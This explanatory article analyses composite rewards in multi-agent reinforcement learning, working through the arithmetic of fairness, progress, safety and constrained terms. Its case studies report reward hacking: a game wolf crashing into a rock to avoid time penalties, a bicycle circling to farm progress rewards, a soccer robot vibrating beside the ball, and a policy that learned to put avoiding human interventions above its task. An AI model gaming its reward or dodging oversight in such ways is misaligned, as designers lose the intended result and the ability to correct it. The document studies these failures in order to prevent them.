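# Composite rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how fairness, progress and safety terms distort or conflict

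## How several goals are put into one reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that lead to higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning does this with several learners at once, such as warehouse robots, drones, simulated cars or characters in a game. Designers usually have several goals for such a team. Warehouse robots, for example, should find work, get to it quickly, share it evenly, finish it and avoid collisions. The usual training methods accept only one number per step, so the designer scores each goal separately and adds the scores into a composite reward. The agents learn whatever behaviour increases this total, which can include behaviour the designer did not intend.

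### One learner

An agent is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it finds itself in some state (for a robot, roughly where it and everything around it are), and its policy, a rule that maps states to actions, picks the next move. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting state to an end such as a finished delivery or a time limit. Training aims at the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted:

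G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away, and slightly less, 0.84, if it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count. Murphy also interprets γ as the chance of surviving each step, so the agent behaves as if everything could stop at each step with probability 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, this means planning over roughly 100 steps.

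The value of a state is the expected return from it. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the example of a three-cell corridor in which a step succeeds 80% of the time and entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the value V of the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because a failed step leaves the agent in the same cell one time step later. Solving this gives V = 0.976. The left-hand cell is one move further from the reward and has a value of 0.857.

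### Several learners

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of agents that share a state, each with its own actions and reward function. All agents act at once, and their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward. An agent's return therefore depends on every agent's policy, so its best policy can be defined only for given policies of the others.

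The usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own. Zhang and colleagues note that a game with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 always has at least one equilibrium and may have several. An equilibrium need not be good for any agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

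Designers can change the game by changing which rewards each agent receives. If each agent in the dilemma receives the sum of the two payoffs, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both defect, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. *DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared reward of this kind for a robot team, adding up all the robots' individual rewards at every step. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each drone receives both an individual reward for its own flying and a team reward for advancing and arriving together.

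Sharing a reward removes the conflict of interest, but the agents still have to coordinate. Say two robots share a reward of 10 if both lift a crate, −5 if only one tries and the crate tips over, and 1 if both leave it and sweep the floor. Both lifting is an equilibrium, but so is both sweeping, because a robot that switches to lifting alone lowers the reward from 1 to −5. Each robot does better to sweep as long as its partner lifts less than two times in seven. A central planner choosing both robots' actions would have both lift, but Garrido-Merchán warns against assuming the same of agents that learn independently.

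A central planner would have to choose among joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents, as *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) points out. Ten robots with five moves each already have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. Many systems therefore use central training with decentralised execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common form. During training, normally in a simulator, a "critic" that can use information about the whole team estimates how well the team is doing, and the training method uses these estimates to adjust each agent's policy. Afterwards, each agent acts only on what it has itself observed. This matters particularly for fairness, because a reward that compares the trips of all the robots is easy to calculate in a simulator,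 even if no robot in the field could calculate it.

### The weighted sum and its usual parts

In its most common form the composite reward is

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ,

where each R is one term and each w is the weight the designer gives it. Most of the terms in use fall into five kinds. The examples in the table come from an imaginary team of delivery robots.

| Term | When the agent receives it | Example |
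|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | on finding or visiting something new | 0.5 for the first look into an unmapped room |
| Progress term | on getting closer to a target or doing part of a task | 0.1 for every metre nearer to the parcel |
| Fairness term | according to how evenly costs or benefits are spread | a deduction that grows with the gap between the longest and the shortest trip |
| Completion bonus | once, on finishing | 5 for handing over the parcel |
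| Penalty | on an unwanted event | −1 for a collision |

Some published rewards have only a few terms. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives a robot 0.5 the first time it reaches its goal and 1 more when all robots are on their goals at the same time, and subtracts 1 for a collision. A robot that collides with another once and still finishes with its team gets a total of 0.5 before discounting.

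Other designers combine many terms in one reward. *Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments* (2025) combines a bonus of 6,000 for a collision-free capture, a bonus for entering new map cells, guidance along a planned path, and penalties for each step, for collisions and for standing still. Part of the path guidance is potential-based shaping, an added reward equal to the discounted change in a score given to each state, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The drone study's exploration bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n + 1) as a count n rises, so it has halved when n reaches 3.

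Adding the terms together loses information. A total of 4 may come from a delivery with one collision (5 − 1) or from forty metres of approach with no delivery, and the learning method receives the same reward for both. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) discusses an alternative, the vector reward, which keeps one number per goal. This gives the agent finer feedback, but it takes more computation and the goals still have to be balanced somewhere else.

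### Why the weight does not settle how much a term matters

The weights in a composite reward are a poor guide to the priorities among its goals. The simplest reason is that the size of each term also depends on its units. Measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres makes a progress term a hundred times larger, even if its weight stays the same.

The sizes of the rewards and penalties within a term also matter. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses a three-part reward for a robot moving among people, with weights of 1 for a base reward, 0.03 for progress and 0.0075 for a penalty on fast turning. The base reward combines several goals. Reaching the destination adds 1, hitting a person subtracts 0.5, hitting an obstacle subtracts 0.05, and coming within 0.2 metres of a person subtracts up to 0.025 per quarter-second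 step. Hitting a person therefore carries the same penalty as about twenty steps, or five seconds, of almost touching one. The three weights don't show this equivalence, and judging whether it is right requires considering the people around the robot.

Then there is frequency. A reward of c at every step, for ever, has a return of

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward received at every step indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 times its per-step value. A reward of 0.05 per step is therefore worth as much as an immediate one-time bonus of 5. If a robot can collect 0.06 per step by staying near a parcel, and delivering the parcel ends the episode with a bonus of 5, then never delivering it is worth 6 and is the better plan.

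The figure c/(1 − γ) is an upper limit, since episodes end. Over 100 steps, a reward of 0.05 per step adds up to 3.17 after discounting. A bonus of 5 is also discounted if it comes late, and after 100 steps it is worth only 1.83 at the start. The balance also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.05 per step forever is worth 0.5, a tenth of an immediate bonus of 5. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the agents plan further ahead therefore multiplies the discounted total of every per-step term by up to ten, even if the weights stay the same.

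The same arithmetic applies to penalties. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a robot arm to reach a goal among pillars, with a success bonus of 5 and a collision penalty of 0.2 for each step spent inside a pillar. Ignoring discounting, 25 such steps cancel the bonus. The search-and-capture team's reward of 6,000 for an immediate clean capture is an extreme case. At γ = 0.99, the time penalty would have to reach 60 per step before the discounted penalties for an endless chase totalled 6,000.

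A reward term can also be large without affecting the agent's behavior. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of reward terms is the weighted sum of their values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to learn a separate value estimate for each term. It defines a term's influence as the distance between the action the agent would choose with the term and the action it would choose without it. In the paper's illustration, one term contributes a great deal of value but has little influence because the agent receives most of that value whatever it does. Another has little influence because a stronger term outweighs it. For example, a reward of 1 point per step doesn't affect a robot's decisions if the episode has a fixed length, but it rewards the robot for not finishing if the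 robot can end the episode early.

Some rewards, however, are fairly robust to changes in their weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated human arms to press buttons and follow targets. In the button task, when the reward had no term for muscular effort, any completion bonus from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% accuracy, though larger bonuses slowed training. Smaller bonuses worked better in the tracking task, and the paper suggests this may be because the arm could earn the bonus many times in a trial, so the total grew large. The weights that needed care were those on effort and distance, which conflict with each other. The same seems to apply to teams, where weights matter most when terms conflict, as fairness and speed often do.

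### Measuring fairness

A fairness term needs a number for how evenly something is spread, and first a decision about what to spread. Liu and colleagues compare the tasks, asking how well the team served each one relative to its importance. Other designers compare the robots. For a list of n numbers x₁ to xₙ, here the distances 2, 3 and 4 that three robots travelled, the measures in common use are these:

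| Measure | Formula | Result for 2, 3, 4 | Result if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation ÷ mean | 0.272 | 0 |
| Inverse coefficient of variation | mean ÷ standard deviation | 3.67 | no finite value |
| Jain's index | (Σx)² ÷ (n × Σx²) | 0.931 | 1 |
| Gini index | sum of the gaps over all ordered pairs ÷ (2n² × mean) | 0.148 | 0 |
| Max-min | the result of whoever is worst off | 4, the longest trip | the common value |

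The mean of the three distances is 3. Their squared deviations are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.667, so the standard deviation is 0.816. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives 3.67. (Statistical software that divides by n − 1 instead of n would give a standard deviation of 1 and a ratio of 3.) For Jain's index, the distances sum to 9 and their squares sum to 4 + 9 + 16 = 29, so the index is 81/(3 × 29) = 0.931.

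Liu and colleagues report both the inverse coefficient and Jain's index. For any one list the two carry the same information, because Jain's index equals 1/(1 + CV²), but they behave differently as rewards. When the distances change to 3, 3 and 3.1, Jain's index rises only slightly, to 0.9998, while the inverse coefficient rises to 64. A designer who uses the inverse coefficient as a reward term has to cap it, or it will far outweigh the other terms in the sum when the distances are nearly equal.

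*Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) lists work on the Gini index and on max-min fairness. The Gini work includes a method for allocating resources in multi-robot systems that weighs total utility against inequality. Max-min fairness tries to make the worst-off member as well off as possible. When lower numbers are better, as with distances, this means minimizing the largest one.

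The ratio measures don't account for how far the robots travel overall. Distances of 20, 30 and 40 get the same score as 2, 3 and 4. If distances of 2, 3 and 4 become 4, 4 and 4, the score rises to perfectly fair, although two robots travel further and none travels less. Max-min at least doesn't reward this change, since the longest trip is still 4.

### A wrong reward or a failed search

The intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not the reward measures it. The proxy is the reward used in training to stand in for that goal. Reward hacking is scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the intended goal. Ibrahim and colleagues list reward hacking among the general pitfalls of reward design and describe it as exploiting loopholes to earn high rewards without the desired result.

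A team can behave poorly after training even if its reward is correct. Murphy distinguishes a misspecified reward, whose maximum is something nobody wanted, from a correct reward that is hard to optimise, typically because it is zero almost everywhere and the agent seldom reaches the goal by chance. To help tell which problem they have, designers can script the behaviour they want and add up the reward it would earn. If the trained team earns more than that while serving the goal worse, the reward is misspecified. If it earns less, training failed to find the behaviour that earns more. The reward may still be misspecified in that case, since a better search might have found a loophole.

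The robot arm is an example of failed search. In early runs any collision ended the episode, and the policy trained without the added safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The study treats this as a failure to learn, and its remedy was to let episodes continue after a collision, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. But this also changed the task, because the arm can now spend five steps passing through a pillar, lose 1 in penalties, and still collect its bonus of 5.

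Giving a reward term more weight does not always improve the quality it measures. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave one quality of a language model's output more weight, but that quality did not improve. The paper suggests this may be because a single dominant term gave the training too little variation to learn from. Equal weights do not guarantee balance either, because a language model often maximises the easier of two objectives at the expense of the harder (*GDPO*, 2026).

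A team can also fail to reach the best joint policy even when the reward ranks it highest. For example, two robots with a shared reward may keep sweeping the floor, even though lifting a crate together would give a higher reward, because neither can increase the reward by changing only its own policy.

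## Time, collision and capture terms in a wolf-and-sheep game

In March 2021 a story about a small computer game spread across Chinese social media. The designers had wanted a learning program to steer a wolf towards sheep. After many rounds of training, the wolf ran into a rock and died instead. The fullest English account is ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the newsletter in which Jeff Ding translates Chinese writing on AI. According to this account, the reward had three terms:

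| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Catching a sheep | +10 |
| Running into a rock | −1 |
| Each second of delay in catching a sheep | −0.1 |

The designers first trained the wolf for 20,000 iterations, and it got worse and worse at catching sheep. It had learned that hitting a boulder lost fewer points than chasing sheep and failing.

Many users of Weibo, a microblogging site, saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the sheep to promotions and bonuses that never arrive, and the rock to *tangping* ("lying flat"), slang for giving up overtime and competition. Others blamed the designers' choice of rewards. Sdust replied in a video that the main problem was too little training, and that the wolf eventually learned to catch the sheep after more iterations.

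The game is thinly documented. ChinAI summarises an article by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, which reported on the designers and the online reaction. An earlier issue, *China's Tech Industry and Carbon Neutrality*, mentioned the game the week after the story spread, but reported only that crashing "somehow" earned more points than catching nothing. The later summary gives the rewards and explains the crashing, but omits the map, speeds, time limit, discount factor and learning curve, and doesn't say whether the sheep were also learning. The crashing is plausible because the published rewards would produce it under ordinary conditions. Only Sdust's statement supports the claim that longer training stopped it.

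### When a crash beats a chase

Ignoring discounting, a chase that fails after T seconds costs 0.1T, while a crash costs 1. The crash is therefore cheaper once T exceeds 10. (The wolf also pays for the time it takes to reach the rock. If that takes two seconds, the crash costs 1.2 and the limit moves to 12 seconds.)

A chase may also succeed. If it takes T seconds either way and ends in a catch with probability p, its expected return is 10p − 0.1T. This is better than the −1 for a crash when

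p > (T − 10)/100.

For a 20-second chase, hunting is worthwhile only if the chance of a catch is above 10%. That threshold rises to 20% for a 30-second chase and 50% for a 60-second chase. Shorter successful chases change the 10% estimate only slightly. If catches average 10 seconds and failures average 20, the break-even chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Designers can do this calculation for any reward before training.

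The discount factor matters more. At γ = 0.99 per second, a failed chase is penalized more than a crash once it lasts about 10.5 seconds, almost the same as without discounting. At γ = 0.9 per second, the time penalties of even an endless chase add up to only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which is no more than the crash penalty, so the wolf would have had no reason to hit the rock.

Early in training, the wolf moves more or less at random. Suppose it catches a sheep in 2% of its 20-second chases. Chasing then yields an average reward of 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, while wandering into a rock early in an episode yields about −1. Training makes the higher-reward behaviour more frequent, so the wolf crashes more often. Each crash also ends the episode before a chase can begin. If the wolf chases in one episode out of a hundred, the next 10,000 episodes contain 100 chases and about two catches, which is very little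 to learn hunting from.

A wolf that caught a sheep in 80% of its chases would earn 8 − 2 = 6. Good hunting therefore earns far more than crashing, but a beginner that improves its catch rate from 2% to 9% still earns less than if it crashed. Since the desired behaviour would score well if it were scripted, the problem was more a failed search than a wrong reward. That supports Sdust's explanation over ChinAI's description of the system as "misspecified". But longer training helps only if the wolf still chases sheep occasionally, and the critics were right that different rewards would have made hunting easier to discover.

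If the sheep also learned and became better at fleeing, the wolf's chance of a catch could fall from 15% to 8%. The return from a 20-second chase would then drop from −0.5 to −1.2, making crashing the better choice even though the wolf was as skilled as before.

### Ending the episode to escape penalties

The wolf's crash reflects a more general effect. An agent receives no reward after its episode ends, so it has an incentive to end the episode early if the remaining rewards are negative and to keep going if they are positive. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows this for idealised agents, which seek or avoid "death" depending on the sign of their rewards.

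*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tasks for finding faults in learning algorithms, includes two that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. It should stay in the first task, where every reward is +1, and leave in the second, where every reward is −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards leaving does badly on the first task and well on the second, but for the wrong reason. Designers who test only on tasks where the goal is to finish quickly could easily miss this fault.

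A penalty at every step gives the agent a reason to end the episode quickly. If success is the only way to end it, the agent hurries towards success. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that an agent with only negative rewards may end the episode another way if that is faster. The wolf could end the episode by catching the sheep or by hitting a rock, and the rock was easier to reach because it didn't move.

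When an agent earns positive rewards over time, ending the episode early punishes it, because it loses the rewards it could still have earned. In *DeepMimic* (2018), simulated characters earn rewards for imitating recorded movements. If a character falls, the episode ends and it gets zero for the remaining time, which discourages falling without a separate penalty. This effect can be too strong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) adjusts an existing policy so that a human expert has to stop it less often. In one test, interventions carried no penalty but ended the episode. The policy still learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its success rate collapsed.

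The proposed remedy is to treat the end of the episode as a truncation, so the learning method still counts the estimated value of the next state, as if the task had continued. For the wolf, that estimate would include the time penalties it was trying to avoid.

### What each repair would do

Two hypothetical wolves illustrate what different rewards would encourage. A beginner catches a sheep in 2% of its chases and accidentally hits a rock in 30%, while a skilled wolf catches a sheep in 80% and accidentally hits a rock in 5%. For simplicity, every chase lasts 20 seconds and any accident happens at the end. The table gives the expected undiscounted returns.

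| Reward | Crash at once | Stand still | Beginner's chase | Skilled wolf's chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −2 | −2.1 | 5.95 |
| Crash penalty raised to 10 | −10 | −2 | −4.8 | 5.5 |
| No time penalty | −1 | 0 | −0.1 | 7.95 |
| Crash does not end the episode | −3 | −2 | −2.1 | 5.95 |

Hunting is the best choice for the skilled wolf in every row. The beginner does best by crashing under the original reward and by standing still under each repair. Standing still is a better starting point for learning than crashing, because the episode runs its full length and a few random moves may bring the wolf near a sheep.

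A crash penalty above 0.1T stops deliberate crashes. That threshold is 2 for a 20-second episode and 6 for a 60-second one. But a higher penalty also punishes every accident during a chase more heavily. With a penalty of 10, the beginner should chase only if it catches sheep more often than it hits rocks. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, describe the same dilemma for robots that have to reach a target among obstacles. Low collision penalties can lead to reckless behaviour, and high ones can discourage exploration. Finding a value in between is slow because each candidate reward requires training a new policy. Their method learns which actions lead to unavoidable collisions and removes them from the agent's choices.

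There is a formula for a penalty large enough to rule out crashing in the best policy. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use the condition

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and H is the longest time a crash can take once it has become unavoidable. The agent receives a penalty of C at every step from the crash onwards. With the wolf's rewards, one step per second, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 1.17 per second, equivalent to a single penalty of about 117. The penalty has to be this large to cover the case where the wolf catches a sheep every second until it hits the rock. With such a penalty, the beginner would do better to stand still if it hit a rock in more than one chase in 585.

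Dropping the time penalty removes the reason to crash and leaves the beginner close to the catch rate, just over 3%, that would make hunting worthwhile. However, only discounting then favours a quick catch. At γ = 0.99 per second, a sheep is worth 8.2 if caught after 20 seconds and 6.7 after 40, so a slow hunter loses little.

If a crash doesn't end the episode, it no longer saves any time, and crashing deliberately is worse than doing nothing at every level of skill. But hitting a rock then only adds a penalty of 1. If the wolf can get past the rock after hitting it, the collision is worthwhile whenever the shortcut saves more than ten seconds or raises the chance of a catch by more than 10 percentage points. The robot arm that could pass through a pillar for a small penalty had the same option. Continuing after a crash can also waste training time. *DeepMimic* ended episodes at a fall partly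 because the early data would otherwise have consisted mostly of characters struggling on the ground.

### A cap on collisions instead of a fixed penalty

All of these repairs still require the designer to decide how many points a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning asks for a limit instead. It keeps collisions out of the reward, counts them as a separate cost, and looks for the policy with

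the largest J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected task return, J_C the expected number of collisions per episode and d the cap.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a cap on cost differs from a fixed penalty. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first, but a cap of 8 allows only the second. A fixed penalty also leads to the second policy, but only if the penalty is above 20/7, or about 2.9, per unit of cost. If the first policy's return later rises to 104, the penalty has to be above about 4.9, while the cap stays at 8.

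The most widely used method finds the penalty during training. It maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where the multiplier λ is the current price of a collision, and after each round of training it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η controls how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the team is over the cap and falls while the team is under it, but never below zero.

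Suppose the beginner wolf has a cap of 0.05 collisions per episode, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0. At first it crashes in every episode, so λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.095 per round. After 22 rounds λ reaches 2.09, without anyone having to work out the right penalty. The penalty for crashing now exceeds the 2 points lost by standing still, so the wolf stops crashing. λ then falls by 0.005 per round, and 19 rounds later it is just below 2 and crashing is again the better option. If the wolf always reacts immediately, it settles into a cycle of one round of crashing followed by 19 rounds of standing still. This averages exactly 0.05 collisions per episode, so the wolf meets the cap over the whole cycle but catches no sheep.

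In theory, the right multiplier makes the penalised problem equivalent to the capped one under certain conditions, which usually include the existence of a policy that stays strictly below the cap. This equivalence does not guarantee safety while the multiplier is still changing. The wolf kept colliding for 22 rounds before the multiplier was high enough, and on a real robot those collisions would have caused damage. The cap also applies to an average. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can violate a constraint at particular steps and still stay under the threshold overall. The designer also still has to choose the cap. Honari and colleagues criticise constrained methods because a badly tuned threshold can lead to a poor policy, though "one collision in 20 episodes" is easier to discuss than a weight of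 2.09.

### Several agents under one cap

A shared cap can hide large differences within a team. If ten wolves must average at most 0.05 collisions each per episode, one of them can crash once in half of its episodes as long as the other nine never do.

The multiplier doesn't show which agent caused a violation either. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots carrying a load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the robots get stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation and divides the penalty in proportion. If the violation grows by 0.4 and one robot has three quarters of the influence, that robot receives a penalty of 0.9 and the others receive 0.15 each. The average is still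 0.4, and the multiplier still responds to the team's total.

In the carrying task, this method's rate of safe, successful runs was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. It also improved safe success in a navigation task by 11.1% and traffic throughput by 50–68%. But the method needs a differentiable model of the dynamics, and it measures only the size of each robot's influence, so a robot pulling hard to keep the load away from the obstacle could receive a large share of the blame.

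Another option is to give each agent its own multiplier. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent updates its multiplier from the costs it observes, and the team uses the average multiplier when choosing actions. In a team of ten, when one agent breaks its limit, the average therefore rises by only a tenth as much as that agent's own multiplier.

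Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, tested a single shared multiplier on teams in StarCraft battles and on simulated robots. In the battles, the cost was lost units. The robots had a speed limit, and several agents jointly moved each one. The agents learn mostly inside a learned simulator, but the multiplier depends on costs from real episodes. With equal amounts of real experience, the method had lower costs than two existing constrained methods in 23 of 24 combinations of battle and casualty limit, and won more often in 22. On the robots, it earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the other methods, and all three ended within the speed-cost limit.

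Staying within the casualty limits was harder. No method met a limit of zero casualties, and the new method met only 5 of the 12 higher limits. The multiplier approach may be part of the difficulty. Shmueli and Shperberg note that when each agent acts on its own policy, even the best multiplier may not lead to the best policy allowed by the limit. A single agent can mix a safe plan and a risky one in the proportion that just meets the limit, but agents choosing separately can't always coordinate such a mix.

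Further tests on one battle task and one robot task suggested that the problem was how quickly the penalty weight rose. Under a tight limit on the speed penalty, the learned weight rose too slowly and the team exceeded the limit. With a step size ten times larger, the team met the limit but earned less reward. With a fixed weight that counted penalty and reward equally, the team met the same limit with no loss of reward. In the battle task, a team trained with this fixed weight had less than half the casualties of a team trained to ignore them, and it won more often. At five times that weight, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

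## Rewards for getting closer, from a circling bicycle to teams

During a chase, the wolf received only time penalties until it caught a sheep, so an untrained wolf had little to learn from. A progress term helps by rewarding steps towards the target, but it can let an agent collect those rewards repeatedly without ever finishing the task.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. It first had to learn to balance. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes how the program observed the lean of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, then decided how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay upright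 for 1,000 seconds.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then added a destination, so the program had to balance and steer at once. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20–50 metres, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The program earned rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

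Suppose the reward had been one point per metre of approach, with no penalty for riding away. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it back, so each lap earns 60 points. If the goal is a kilometre away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points, while 17 laps earn 1,020. The real circles were up to 100 metres across and centred on the start, but some retellings make the behaviour sound odder than it was. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), for example, describes small circles and a reward for moving near the goal.

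Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a similar case in 1999, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. The retellings include no figures, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, touching the ball on every second step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50 immediate touches. Scoring a goal that ended the episode would be the better plan only if it were worth more than that.

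### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution was potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an added reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves back. To see what this does to the return, take a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

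[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. Every other potential along the way cancels too, and only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum. A closed loop ends in the state where it began, so without discounting the sum is zero. With discounting, it is (γᴺ − 1)Φ(s₀), which can be positive but gives looping no advantage. As the path gets longer, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so the total over an endless future is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

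The sum holds for each path, so it also holds on average when moves have random outcomes. Klassen points out that it applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Many learning methods keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as keeping the original reward and adding the state's potential to each initial Q-value. The potential therefore works as a first guess, which experience later corrects.

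The ideal guess would be the true value of each state under the best policy. A designer who knew those values would have little need for training, but a rough estimate can still help. For a robot that receives a reward of −1 per step and moves as intended 80% of the time, Klassen gives the potential −distance/0.8. Ten cells from the goal, the potential is −12.5 because the robot will need about 12.5 steps to get there.

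How much a potential speeds up learning varies. On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally more than ordinary progress terms. But they were much less sensitive to their scale, which made them easier to tune. The proof helps explain this, since doubling a potential doubles a constant that is the same for every policy and so does not change their ranking.

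### Three progress terms in a corridor

A short corridor shows how the choice of progress term can change the best plan. A robot starts four cells from a goal that ends the episode and gives a reward of 5. Directly behind the robot is an exit that also ends the episode, with no reward. The discount factor is 0.99. Designers might add one of three progress terms:

- minus the distance to the goal after every move, with no charge for leaving by the exit;
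- 1 for each move that brings the robot closer, and nothing for moving away;
- potential-based shaping with Φ = −distance, and Φ = 0 at both the goal and the exit.

The table gives the discounted return of three plans. In the last, the robot moves back and forth forever between its starting cell and the next cell.

| Added term | Go to the goal | Leave by the exit | Pace for ever | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
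| None | 4.85 | 0 | 0 | Goal |
| Minus the distance | −1.11 | 0 | −350 | Exit |
| Reward for approach only | 8.79 | 0 | 50.25 | Pace |
| Potential-based | 8.85 | 4 | 4 | Goal |

Subtracting the distance penalizes every step, so the robot leaves early, as the wolf did by crashing. If there were no exit, this term would do no harm here. A larger completion bonus would also fix the problem, but the bonus needed grows quickly with the corridor's length. Without discounting, it must exceed 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for a start four cells away and 190 for one twenty cells away.

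If the robot is rewarded for moving closer to the goal but not penalised for moving away, it paces back and forth, much as the bicycle circled. The goal reward would have to be about 49 to make the robot finish. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, however, pacing is worth 5.26 and going to the goal is worth 7.08, so the robot finishes without any change to the reward.

The potential-based term adds exactly 4 to each plan, because the starting cell has a potential of −4. A robot that stands still four cells from the goal gets 0.99 × (−4) + 4 = 0.04 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 4 over an endless wait. A robot that goes to the goal gets the same total from the term, so the positive reward at each step doesn't favor standing still.

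### Potentials at the end of an episode

The proof for episodes that never end relies on the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinking to zero as N grows. If an episode ends after N steps, this term remains and acts as a hidden bonus for ending in state s_N. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) therefore requires a potential of zero in every state that ends the episode.

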